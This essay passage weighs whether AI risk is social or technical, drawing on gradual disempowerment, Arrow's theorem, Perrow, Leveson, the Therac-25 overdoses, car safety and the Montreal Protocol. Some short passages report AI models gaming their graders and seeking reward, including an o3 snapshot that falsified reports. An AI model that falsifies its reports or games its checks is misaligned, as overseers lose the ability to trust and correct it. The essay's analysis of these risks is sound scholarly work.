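He concludes, "It is not control that fundamentally matters: it's the power conferred." He thinks it matters little whether a person or a rogue machine wields that power, and that alignment research brings that power closer by speeding up AI development. His main worry is that science may contain what he calls a recipe for ruin, a cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity. He says nobody knows of one yet. If none exists, much of his argument loses its force.

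The objection Nielsen takes most seriously is that institutions will cope, as they did with damage to the ozone layer. Governments could control the equipment for making DNA, for example, and AI could help them. He expects this to work for a while, but only if AI improves slowly enough for institutions to keep up. His argument only partly supports the view that AI risk is social. It counts against the idea that well-behaved machines would make us safe, but it also attributes much of the danger to what nature allows people to build, which no social reform can change.

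*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a catastrophe with neither a cultist nor a rogue machine. In it, Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. In the United States, payments for labour come to about 60% of national output and consumer spending to about 70%. Firms have to please consumers because consumers have money, and consumers have money mainly because firms need their work. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' labour has a similar reason to look after them.

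If AI can do the work more cheaply, this dependence weakens. Firms that insist on human judgement lose business to firms that don't. Firms that profit from replacing people can spend more on shaping laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect their position. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI profits has little reason to care whether its citizens have a say. In a milder outcome, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but lose their influence over what the economy is for. In a worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

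Every AI system in this account may do just what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues write that methods of aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient", and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their place in society. These two trends might conflict, because developers pay for better AI out of sales and investment, which could both shrink if most households lost their income. Kulveit and colleagues allow for an economy that sells mainly to AI operations, which could keep growing without household customers. No past case can settle the matter, since every economy so far has depended on human work.

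Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, states a more general principle, that alignment "does not compose". Even if every AI system meets its specification, a group of them may not behave well together, and the society that uses them may not either. In one of Großmann's examples, a program uses crime records to decide where to send police. Officers record more crime in the districts they visit because they are there to see it, so the program sends still more officers to the same places. Ensign and colleagues, whose work Großmann cites, showed that this can become a runaway feedback loop even if officers record crime accurately wherever they go.

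In another example, a small group of hackers encounters an unfamiliar kind of software and would normally give up. An aligned system explains how the software is organised, helps them read its logs and adapts some existing code. Each answer is permissible, but together they make the attack feasible. AI can also overwhelm institutions that rely on tasks taking time. A public agency can handle the complaints that people have time to write, but perhaps not the number that AI can write for them.

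Großmann cites experiments in which groups of AI agents did worse on ethical measures than agents working alone. Aligning the group as a whole might address this, but even a well-aligned group has to deal with people, institutions and changing incentives, so the same problem recurs between the group and the society around it.

The principle is sound but establishes less than the paper's title suggests. Hardly any safety measure guarantees that a system will be safe just because its parts are, and Großmann agrees that alignment is an important way to control risk. The policing example does not depend on AI, since a police chief with a paper map and the same records could create the same loop. Großmann considers the objection that alignment is meant to prevent only catastrophes, and replies that in a complex society nobody can reliably identify these in advance. That is a good reason to monitor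 AI systems after their release, but it is little help in estimating how often harmless-looking behaviour will add up to a catastrophe.

### Whose intentions count

Social alignment requires an account of what society wants, but people who disagree may not have consistent preferences as a group. Suppose three people must decide what a chatbot should do when someone asks about a dangerous dose of a medicine. It could refuse, answer with a warning, or answer without one.

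- Ana prefers refusing to warning, and warning to simply answering.
- Ben prefers warning to simply answering, and simply answering to refusing.
- Carla prefers simply answering to refusing, and refusing to warning.

Ana and Carla outvote Ben to put refusing above warning. Ana and Ben outvote Carla to put warning above simply answering. But Ben and Carla outvote Ana to put simply answering above refusing, so the group has gone round in a circle. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed this problem with voting in 1785. As Korinek and Balwit recount, the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that no general method of combining people's rankings avoids such trouble, short of letting one person decide everything. (His proof assumes a few conditions that most people would find reasonable.)

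Someone therefore has to choose how to settle the disagreement, and that choice favours some people over others. The philosopher Travis LaCroix builds a theory of alignment around this problem in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), borrowing from economists who study how one person, the principal, gets another to act on their behalf. An AI system can fail because its objective is wrong or because people cannot tell what it is doing. Even with a perfect objective and full transparency, it can serve one group at another's expense. In predictive policing, for instance, the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct the software. Instead of asking whether a system is aligned, LaCroix would ask whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", and thinks that institutions have to keep answering that question.

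The usual reply is that developers can use principles from a fair process without finding the one correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for a single value system, but notes that people must then agree on what makes a process fair. The answer may also keep changing, since AI systems that millions of people talk to could change the values those people use to judge the systems.

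Few people in the field would dispute much of this. OpenAI has said that the choice of values for AI requires public deliberation. The more important question is how much of the danger it affects. Korinek and Balwit observe that people who disagree about a great deal can still agree on some rankings, such as that saving lives is better than not saving them. An AI system could respect those rankings even if society has no settled view on other matters. Someone who works only on preventing human extinction can rely on such agreement and needs no theory of fairness. But people still disagree about how much risk to accept and for what benefit. A patient waiting for a cure might accept a risk from faster AI development that a healthy person would not.

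### Accident, misuse and structure

Much writing on AI risk divides it into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which someone uses a system to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division leaves too much out because both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to the engineer who should have been more careful or the criminal someone should have stopped. They proposed a third category, structure, for the ways in which technology and the situations people find themselves in make harm more likely. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

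Structural risk can arise in two ways. In one, technology changes people's incentives, as railways may have done before the First World War. Mobilisation timetables were so tightly linked that governments had to commit quickly and completely, and some historians think this helped to start and spread the war, even though the trains worked as intended. AI could have a similar effect if it helped one country find another's hidden nuclear missiles. In a crisis, the threatened country might strike first for fear of losing its missiles, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

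Existing incentives can also shape the technology. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian, and many commentators blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that braking too readily would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing their unit.

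Such pressures are harder to relieve between countries, because no one has authority over all of them. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from acting "at machine speed", but his counterpart in another country could say the same.

The argument from competition bears mainly on accidents, because it explains why a company would release a system it knew might misbehave, though the incentive to release it is structural. Nielsen's cultist is a case of misuse. Gradual disempowerment is almost entirely structural, since it can happen without anyone making a mistake or meaning harm. The argument over whose intentions count affects where people draw the lines between these categories, so it doesn't belong to any one of them. For example, if a government tells an AI system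 to monitor its critics and the system complies, the government and its critics will disagree about whether this is normal use or misuse.

The exemption argument fits accidents best, since its main evidence concerns behaviour that training produces by mistake. It only partly covers misuse. Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but this does not help once someone trains the refusals away or builds a system without them. The argument does not cover structural harm from systems that work properly.

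### Three meanings of "root"

People who say the root of AI risk is social may be answering any of three questions: what does the harm, what makes that thing dangerous, or why people built it and put it to use in that state. The answers can differ within a single case. In the Uber crash, a car killed the pedestrian. The car was dangerous because its emergency brake was off, and it was on the road in that condition because the engineers were worried about competitors and about their own jobs.

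Much of the dispute over alignment comes from mixing up these questions. Suppose a company rushes out a model that learned to get high scores from its grader, because a rival is about to release a similar one. The exemption argument is about what makes the model dangerous, and the competition argument is about why the company released it. Accepting one gives no reason to reject the other.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to reconcile with the exemption argument. In this scenario, firms and governments adopt AI because they compete with one another, and they become dangerous because they no longer need people. They do the harm in the ordinary course of business, and no machine has a flaw that an engineer could repair. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about how likely this is, the exemption argument misses a large part of the danger, even if it describes the rest well.

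Defenders of alignment have a strong reply to anyone who calls AI risk a social problem only because of why people build AI. By that standard, every engineering problem is social. People build bridges to cross rivers, and contractors who bid against one another have a reason to save on steel, yet nobody calls a thicker girder a technological fix for greed. If competition behind a hazard were enough to discredit a technical remedy, it would discredit nearly all safety engineering, not just alignment.

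Critics can answer that competition is a much more specific cause than the wish to cross rivers. Nobody wants to abolish that wish, but governments regularly change the terms of competition. If a rule had required Uber's test cars to keep their emergency braking switched on, the crash would probably not have happened, even with the same engineers, software and ambitions. In the race model, a $5 billion fine for trimming raises each developer's expected earnings from $5 billion to $25 billion without any technical advance, and nobody ends up paying the fine. Zwetsloot and Dafoe name regulation and legal liability as the usual ways to make such changes within a country. For changes between countries, they point to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Felstead suggests a law requiring developers to stop when a system passes certain capability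 thresholds. Such a law would also largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring.

This answers the objection that the argument proves too much, because it identifies a cause that people could change and explains what would happen if they did. It does not show that they will. Felstead sees no sign that Congress is about to pass such a law, and the missile treaty ended when the United States withdrew in 2002. Krueger observed that the world has not solved climate change despite roughly forty years of scientific agreement, and that scientists do not yet agree about AI.

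Changing the incentives also works only if developers know what to do instead. The race model assumes that taking full care over safety removes the added risk. If nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe, and careful developers therefore add as much risk as careless ones, all four could obey the rule against trimming and still expect only $5 billion each. A ban on releasing such systems would remove the risk while it held, but lifting it safely would require the knowledge that alignment researchers are trying to find.

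## The case that no machine hazard is purely technical

Many people who study accidents attribute them, even in aircraft and reactors, to a sociotechnical system, meaning the machine together with the people who build, run, pay for and inspect it. The exemption argument compares AI to aircraft and reactors because engineers reduce their dangers with stronger spars and containment buildings. If the people who study accidents are right, this comparison doesn't show that AI's dangers are purely technical, because those of aircraft and reactors aren't either.

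### Accidents that backups cannot prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his account after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). A *Book Review* of it, written for a university course, explains the two features he blamed. A system has interactive complexity if separate small failures can combine in ways its operators did not expect and cannot understand at the time. It has tight coupling if a change in one part quickly and strongly affects the others, leaving nobody time to think. Something is nearly always out of order in a large system, so a system with both features will sooner or later turn a few minor faults into a major accident. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

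Engineers usually respond to the risk of failure by adding a backup. Perrow objected that backups add parts, and so more ways for parts to interact. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Better organisation doesn't easily solve the problem either. Operators need freedom to act at once, because nobody can write rules for surprises, but they also need central control, because whatever one of them does immediately affects the rest. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems where an accident would be extremely serious.

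Dulac and colleagues accept most of his diagnosis but think he gave up too soon, because backups are only one way to make a system safer, and among the least effective. Engineers can also simplify a design, loosen its coupling or replace a hazardous material. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart that someone can correct a mistake before it matters. Engineers also don't have to foresee every accident, just as shipbuilders can supply lifeboats without listing all the ways a ship might sink.

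### When every part works

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who co-wrote that paper, is a leading advocate of system safety, which treats safety as a property of the whole sociotechnical system. In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, she traces the approach to American aerospace engineers working on long-range missiles in the 1950s. Perrow had concentrated on failures, but Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that accidents also happen when nothing fails. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed even though its legs and software both met their specifications. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and produced stray electrical signals, which was normal. The programmers had been instructed to treat such signals as a sign that the craft had landed, so their software shut down the engines.

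Leveson therefore separates reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specification for a given time under given conditions. Safety is the absence of unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably make chemicals while poisoning its neighbours. A stronger tank will fail less often, but it may do more damage when it bursts, because the pressure inside will be higher.

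Leveson also thinks that calling one event the root cause of an accident is arbitrary. Investigators trace events backwards and stop when they reach something familiar, something they can correct or something their organisation finds politically acceptable. This is a problem for the exemption argument, which says that a technical remedy acts on *the* cause of the danger, because on her view it can only act on one cause among several. It is equally a problem for critics who say that the root of AI risk is social, since they have also chosen where to stop.

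### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had installed eleven of the machines. Each machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays, which required a beam current about a hundred times as strong. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the stronger beam came on without the X-ray equipment in place, the patient would receive an enormous dose.

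The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam from starting unless the equipment was in order. On the Therac-25, AECL left much of this work to software, which one programmer had written over several years, reusing code from older models. AECL excluded programming errors from its 1983 safety analysis. It estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, and did not justify the figure.

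In March 1986 an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. She finished within the roughly eight seconds the software took to set the machine's magnets, and for most of that time it did not register changes. One part of the program moved the turntable to the position for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays, and nothing compared the two. When she started the treatment, the machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manuals did not explain, and indicated a large underdose. She pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did; a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. The patient died five months later. Simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, instead of the 180 his doctors had prescribed.

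Perrow's account fits this accident well. Parts of the program that ran at the same time interacted in a way that depended on the operator's typing speed, and the beam did its damage before anyone could react. That day the intercom to the treatment room was also broken and the video monitor was unplugged. Leveson's idea that accidents can happen without a failure fits less neatly, because the code was faulty. Leveson and Turner point out that this was unusual, since most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in what people ask the software to do. The Therac-20 had the same fault. At the University of Chicago, new students who used that machine sometimes blew its fuses three times a week, and a physicist traced this to the same kind of editing. Protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so nobody could have learned from the code alone whether the fault would kill a patient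 or blow a fuse.

AECL handled the first reports of injury badly. After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it out, and the company's engineers told him it could not. After the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL could not reproduce the fault, so it guessed a switch had failed. It redesigned the switches and claimed this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Staff in Yakima, Washington, relied on that claim when a third patient developed striped burns, and they X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the pattern. AECL wrote to them that the machine could not have caused the damage and that there had "apparently been no other instances" of it.

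The physicist at Tyler said the company told him much the same in March 1986. His clinic put its machine back into use on 7 April, and four days later the machine fatally injured a second patient. He and the operator then found the fault by practising until they could type fast enough to reproduce it. At the time, American rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries, and the clinics learned of one another's accidents mainly by word of mouth.

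In September 1985 a consultant for the Hamilton clinic had recommended that an independent device check the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one. In January 1987 the beam of a machine at Yakima came on with the turntable in the wrong place, and a patient who already had terminal cancer received an overdose that contributed to his death. The software normally checked the position, but it skipped the check whenever a counter stood at zero. The counter went up by one each time the set-up routine ran, and because it could go no higher than 255, it returned to zero on every 256th run. The operator pressed a button at one of those moments. An independent check would very probably have stopped the beam. American and Canadian regulators then had AECL advise clinics to stop routine use, and AECL's repairs finally included hardware interlocks.

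Both sides of the dispute over alignment can cite this history. The Therac-20 is close to a controlled comparison, because it had the same programming fault as the Therac-25 and shared a developer with it, but did no harm. Its hardware prevented the harm, and would have protected patients however badly the company treated their complaints. But AECL knew about such hardware, chose to leave it out of the Therac-25, and then for more than a year put off requests to add some of it back. The repair was technical, but it came late because of how the company handled evidence that it was needed.

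### More technology as the answer to technology

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this tradition to AI. Their title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about the car industry, and AUC is a common measure of how well a model sorts cases. They say the preconditions of disaster are widespread in information technology. Their list includes cultures that suppress bad news, permanent rush, weak internal controls, short-term financial thinking, poor perception or concealment of risk, poor communication, and a belief in technical solutions to human concerns. They then draw six lessons from past disasters:

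| Precondition | An earlier case | How it appears in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | Challenger space shuttle | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Bad incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush | USS Scorpion, a submarine | Talk of an "AI race" and rapid product cycles |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Companies sideline research on harms |
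| Trust in safe components | Many security breaches | Developers leave safety to filters and guard models |
| Shifting of responsibility | Uber's self-driving car | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's test showed that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. In response, the department changed the assumptions in its model, and about two and a half years later the bank collapsed. After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could hardly control.

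Cases like these show how a disaster can happen, but not how much each precondition raises the risk. If rush and short-term thinking are as common in the industry as Kroll and colleagues say, most companies that have them do not suffer a catastrophe. Better evidence comes from the US Navy, which used to lose a submarine every three years on average, according to *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017). After losing the Thresher in 1963, the Navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE, which requires verifiable evidence and prohibits probability estimates like AECL's. The programme had not lost a submarine in the 54 years since, when the old rate would have meant 18 losses. Kroll and colleagues count the Scorpion as a loss, but it sank after the Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to get it back to sea faster. The record suggests that discipline matters a great deal, though much of SUBSAFE's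 discipline applies to the technical work of keeping hulls sound.

Kroll and colleagues also use Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety. Scores for fairness, robustness or alignment describe a model, which is one component of a system, and the system can do harm even when the model scores well. One American health care model used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spend less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias. More accurate cost predictions would not have helped, and in surveillance, greater accuracy can make the harm worse.

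Kroll and colleagues mainly object that alignment and similar methods "treat technology problems as requiring solutions via more or better technology". They call this solutionist because it assumes that people can solve problems that in fact need continual management and repair. The older critics objected to using devices against poverty and war, and Kroll and colleagues extend that objection to devices used against dangers created by other devices. This contradicts the first premise of the exemption argument, that the critique applies only to problems caused by conduct or institutions.

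The charge of solutionism is fair against anyone who expects to solve alignment once and then leave it alone, but not against researchers such as Dung and Mai, who say that every alignment technique may fail. Kroll and colleagues show that rush has caused disasters, but they don't show the same for solutionism. They include it in their list of preconditions but not among the six lessons they illustrate. The closest case they mention is the Therac-25, where AECL trusted its software too much and the remedy was more hardware.

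### A component that makes decisions

Defenders of alignment can reply that some components matter far more than others. The software in the Therac-25 controlled one beam, so a simple circuit could block the danger. An AI agent that can write code, send messages and spend money can do harm in many more ways, and a capable agent might find one that nobody thought to block. The more decisions people hand to a single component, the more its tendencies determine what the whole system does.

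System safety is another reason to care about those tendencies. People can control a process only if they get accurate information about it, and the Therac's operators continued treatment partly because the display showed a low dose. The late snapshot of o3 often falsified reports when it believed its grader would reward this, so a supervisor who relied on its reports would be in much the same position as the operator in Tyler. Better procedures would help only if they included a way to check the model's reports.

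Kroll and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They say a large model only seems to be a single component, because it combines many parts, inputs and human decisions. That may be true, but the model's behaviour still matters just as much. A better answer is that people decide how much autonomy to give the model. A company that lets an agent make payments without approval has made an organisational choice. The reply therefore holds for systems with wide autonomy, but is weaker where people keep that autonomy narrow.

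Alignment may also be closer to system safety than Kroll and colleagues allow. Leveson writes that nearly all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements, and she wants engineers to work harder to find the right ones. The problem with the CoastRunners boat was also a flawed requirement, and working out what to reward is a large part of alignment.

### Where to spend the effort

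If every hazard is sociotechnical, calling AI hazards sociotechnical does not tell anyone what to work on next. Kroll and colleagues concede that it is often hard to say where a system ends and its surroundings begin. An analyst could correctly trace the Therac deaths to a counter, to AECL, to the reporting rules or to the economics of medical equipment.

One system-safety method for narrowing this down is Leveson's STAMP, which starts from the losses people want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that lead to them. Analysts then map who or what can control each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. For the Therac-25, the loss is an overdose, and one hazardous condition is a strong beam with the turntable out of place. The map would show four specific things to fix: software with no independent check, an operator with a misleading display, a manufacturer that did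 not follow up complaints, and hospitals that did not hear about one another's accidents.

Organisational advice can be just as specific. Kroll and colleagues describe how large internet companies give each service an "error budget". For example, a service that may be down for 0.1% of a 30-day month has a budget of about 43 minutes. Once a service exceeds its limit, engineers can hold back new features, because managers agreed to the rule in advance. Companies have their own reasons to avoid downtime, but where the harm falls on other people, Kroll and colleagues expect that regulation will be needed to motivate them.

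The complaint about guidance therefore applies to the slogan but mostly not to the method. It still has some force against the method, because a map of possible failures does not show whether an extra million dollars would do more good in alignment research or in a better system for reporting incidents. Kroll and colleagues say it is an open question whether STAMP will work for AI, whose behaviour comes from data rather than written procedures. They also say that researchers have hardly tested whether popular measures such as documenting datasets improve safety.

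### Dangers that have not happened yet

Kroll and colleagues "reject questions of risk 'from AI'" and from hypothetical future inventions. They say such questions draw attention away from how risk arises in real systems, and that the people who ask them have settled on a narrow set of technical solutions. Both complaints could be true even if the risks were large. The complaints are a reason to study existing systems as well as future ones, but they give no reason to think future systems will be safe.

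Leaving out future systems is also hard to reconcile with work in their own field. *Engineering a Safer World* argues that some losses are now so great that engineers must put more effort into preventing the first accident, rather than only learning from it afterwards. Kroll and colleagues recommend the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. They could fairly answer that a hazard analysis needs a particular system with a particular use, and a machine nobody has designed has neither. Byrnes made a similar point about artificial general intelligence, but took it as a reason to worry. On this point the defenders of alignment have much the stronger argument, and some of the behaviour that concerns them, such as reward-seeking, has already appeared in existing models.

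### Removing the hazard by design

System safety's preferred remedy is often technical. *System safety* (2018) gives the example of a plant that handles radioactive liquids, which can start a chain reaction if workers bring too much of the material together. Managers can train and supervise the workers, or engineers can design containers that cannot come close enough together to start one. Dulac and colleagues likewise recommend plugs that fit only the right socket, so that nobody has to remember which wire goes where. Kroll and colleagues agree that eliminating a hazard through redesign is the "gold standard". If so, answering a technology problem with better technology cannot be solutionist in itself, and they need to narrow their charge of solutionism.

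Engineering may also explain some of the evidence that accidents have social causes. The psychologist James Reason found that human failures had played the dominant part in the major accidents he studied. He also observed that engineered safeguards had made many dangerous technologies largely proof against single failures. Once engineers have dealt with most of the simple technical causes, the remaining accidents will tend to involve people. A list of recent disasters can then make technical work look less important than it was.

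This reply successfully defends technical remedies, but it supports alignment less than it supports a well-shaped container. Anyone can measure a container and see that it works, whereas a model that behaves well in tests may only be doing what the grader rewards. Until developers can tell the difference, the surest way to remove the hazard by design may be to withhold the access a system would need to do serious harm, or not to build it. Leveson makes the same point about nuclear weapons. The best protection against an accidental explosion is not to have the bomb, and engineers cannot settle how much risk to accept in order to have one.

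## The case that a problem's origin does not decide its remedy

One position is that a problem's origin does not show what will work on it, so people have to examine the remedies directly. For example, the danger of nuclear weapons comes entirely from a machine, but not having them is a political remedy. Such cases are a difficulty for the exemption argument, in which a danger's machine origin is taken to mean that engineers can build the remedy. Some critics of alignment also assume that the origin determines the remedy when they say that competition drives AI risk, so the remedy must be rules about competition.

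If origin decided remedy, two of the four cells in this table would be empty:

| Origin of the problem | Mainly technical remedy | Mainly institutional remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A technology | Steering columns that injured drivers in frontal crashes: carmakers fitted columns that absorb energy | Car occupants who left their seat belts unbuckled: states passed laws requiring belts |
| Not a technology | Measles: vaccination | Segregated American schools: a Supreme Court ruling and its later enforcement |

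In *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, the policy scholar Roger Pielke reports that measles killed more than 2.6 million people in 1963 and 95,000 in 2017. Technology did not cause the disease, and changes in human conduct were not the main reason deaths fell. Weinberg himself cited desegregation as a problem that devices could not solve. The desegregation ruling changed little in Southern schools for about ten years, until Congress and federal officials began to enforce it.

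The table shows only the main remedy in each case. Federal standards required the new steering columns, and vaccines need clinics. The four hand-picked cases show that each combination occurs, but not how common it is.

### Safer cars

In his 1966 article, Weinberg praised Ralph Nader's "brilliant observation" that a safer car would cut traffic deaths more quickly, and probably more surely, than a campaign for careful driving. Car crashes are a hazard that technology created, so the classic list of technological fixes already included a remedy for such a hazard. This is a problem for the first premise of the exemption argument, that the critique of such fixes applies only to problems rooted in conduct or institutions.

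A defender could reply that Weinberg counted road deaths as a social problem because he blamed careless drivers. Most people did at the time, as O'Shea (2020) recalls in *Corvairs Do Not Exist Anymore*. In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Nader blamed the design of the car instead of the "nut behind the wheel". So the two men recommended the same remedy for the same deaths but disagreed about the cause.

In 1966, 50,894 people died on American roads, or 5.50 for every 100 million miles driven, according to the Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). By 2024 the rate had fallen to 1.19. Americans drove more than three and a half times as far that year as in 1966, and at the 1966 rate about 181,000 people would have died instead of 39,254. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, estimates the 2025 rate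 at 1.10 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

Nader and the federal standards that followed his book don't account for all of this decline. The rate had already dropped from 24.08 in 1921 to 4.92 in 1961, before it began to rise again. To isolate the part due to vehicles, Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, used NHTSA's comparisons of cars built just before and just after manufacturers added a safety device. One of his examples starts with 1,000 drivers who die in frontal collisions in cars with 1960 equipment. Energy-absorbing steering columns would have prevented 12.1% of those deaths, leaving 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts, if worn, would have prevented 42% of the remaining deaths, leaving 510. Air bags would have prevented 25.3% of those, leaving 381.

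Kahane ran this calculation backwards from recorded deaths and estimated that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Over the same period, the death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81%. Better vehicles alone would have cut the risk to 44% of its old level, and all other factors alone would have cut it to 43%. Multiplying the two gives about 19% of the old level, an 81% fall. The other factors include better roads and medicine and less drunk driving, but also the ageing of the baby boomers, so the 43% doesn't measure what institutions achieved. NHTSA also has an interest in finding that its own rules work, though its estimates come from real crashes. Whether drivers of safer cars take more risks is a separate question.

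Seat belts account for more than 330,000 of the saved lives, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. But belts only work if people buckle them. Federal rules had required belts in new cars since 1968, yet a survey reported by the trade magazine Automotive Fleet in the late 1970s found only about 20% of people using them. Ignorance was not the main obstacle. In a 1985 study commissioned by carmakers and recounted by the Marist Poll, 86% of Americans believed that belts saved lives, but only 41% used them. That figure was probably too high, because MMWR, a federal public health bulletin, put national use at 15% early that year.

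Engineers had already tried a technical fix for this behaviour. Many cars of the 1974 and 1975 model years would not start unless the front-seat belts were fastened. Belt use was higher in those cars, but many owners disconnected the device, and Congress soon scrapped the scheme. A legal remedy lasted longer, beginning in New York, which started requiring belts in December 1984. Observed use there rose from 16% before the law to 57% three months after it took effect, then fell to 46% after nine months, according to the CDC's *Seat Belt Use*. Deaths among vehicle occupants in the state fell by 17% over the first nine months of enforcement. Other states followed, and NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) reports that 91.3% of adults in front seats nationwide wore belts in 2025.

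Kahane counts these gains as lives saved by vehicle technology. The annual total rose from 4,835 in 1984 to more than 11,000 in 1988, as belt laws prompted millions of people to use seat belts that had been in their cars for years. He calls this the only abrupt change in vehicle risk in the period. His figure for technology therefore includes many lives saved partly by state laws. Crediting the legislatures alone would also be misleading, since they could not have required people to wear belts that no one had installed.

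Weinberg was right that safer cars would be a sure remedy, but wrong that they would be a quick one. Old cars stay on the road for years, so in 1975, nine years after his article, vehicle improvements had still cut the risk by less than 10%. Drivers' conduct also still mattered. The overall death rate rose from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.38 in 2021, though cars had not suddenly become more dangerous.

### The ozone layer

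Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) began as a fix for a hazard of early refrigerators, which used gases such as sulphur dioxide and ammonia that could poison people when they leaked. In 1928 chemists working for General Motors found a replacement that was neither toxic nor flammable. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans, foam and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet light.

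The danger came from the chemistry, so the exemption argument would imply a chemical remedy. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1981, when regulation seemed less likely and customers had no reason to pay more for a replacement. It resumed the work in 1986, as governments negotiated limits. In 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont announced the next year that it would stop making them.

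Halving CFC releases was not enough to stop the buildup, because the chemicals last so long. Suppose industry releases a million tonnes a year of a gas that survives in the air for about a century, as one of the main CFCs does. After 30 years, about 26 million tonnes remain, and about 260,000 tonnes break down each year. If industry then cuts its releases to 500,000 tonnes a year, the amount in the air keeps growing. Releases have to fall by about three quarters to stop the rise. Governments could hardly have accepted cuts that deep without another way to run refrigerators. As substitutes became available, governments tightened the Montreal Protocol in 1990 and 1992, and rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996. A fund helped poorer countries convert their factories.

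Countries have now phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty controls. A 2022 United Nations scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica and around 2040 over most of the world. The institutions still have work to do. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Many of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

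Writers on AI often cite the Montreal Protocol as evidence that treaties can work. It is equally good evidence that a treaty is easier to agree on when engineers have an alternative nearly ready, and that engineers may not finish the alternative until a treaty is likely, so the case belongs partly in each column of the table.

### The hydrogen bomb

Weinberg also gave an example of a device that worked against a social problem and created a machine hazard of its own. He thought the hydrogen bomb was the "nearest thing to a Quick Technological Fix" for war, because leaders who feared annihilation would avoid a large war even if they were no wiser or kinder than before. He considered the resulting peace fragile, because an aggressor still gained by striking first and poor countries would not accept their position forever. He proposed another technological fix for each weakness, civil defence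 for the first and huge nuclear desalination plants for the second. He estimated that $4 billion a year would build enough plants to feed ten million more people each year.

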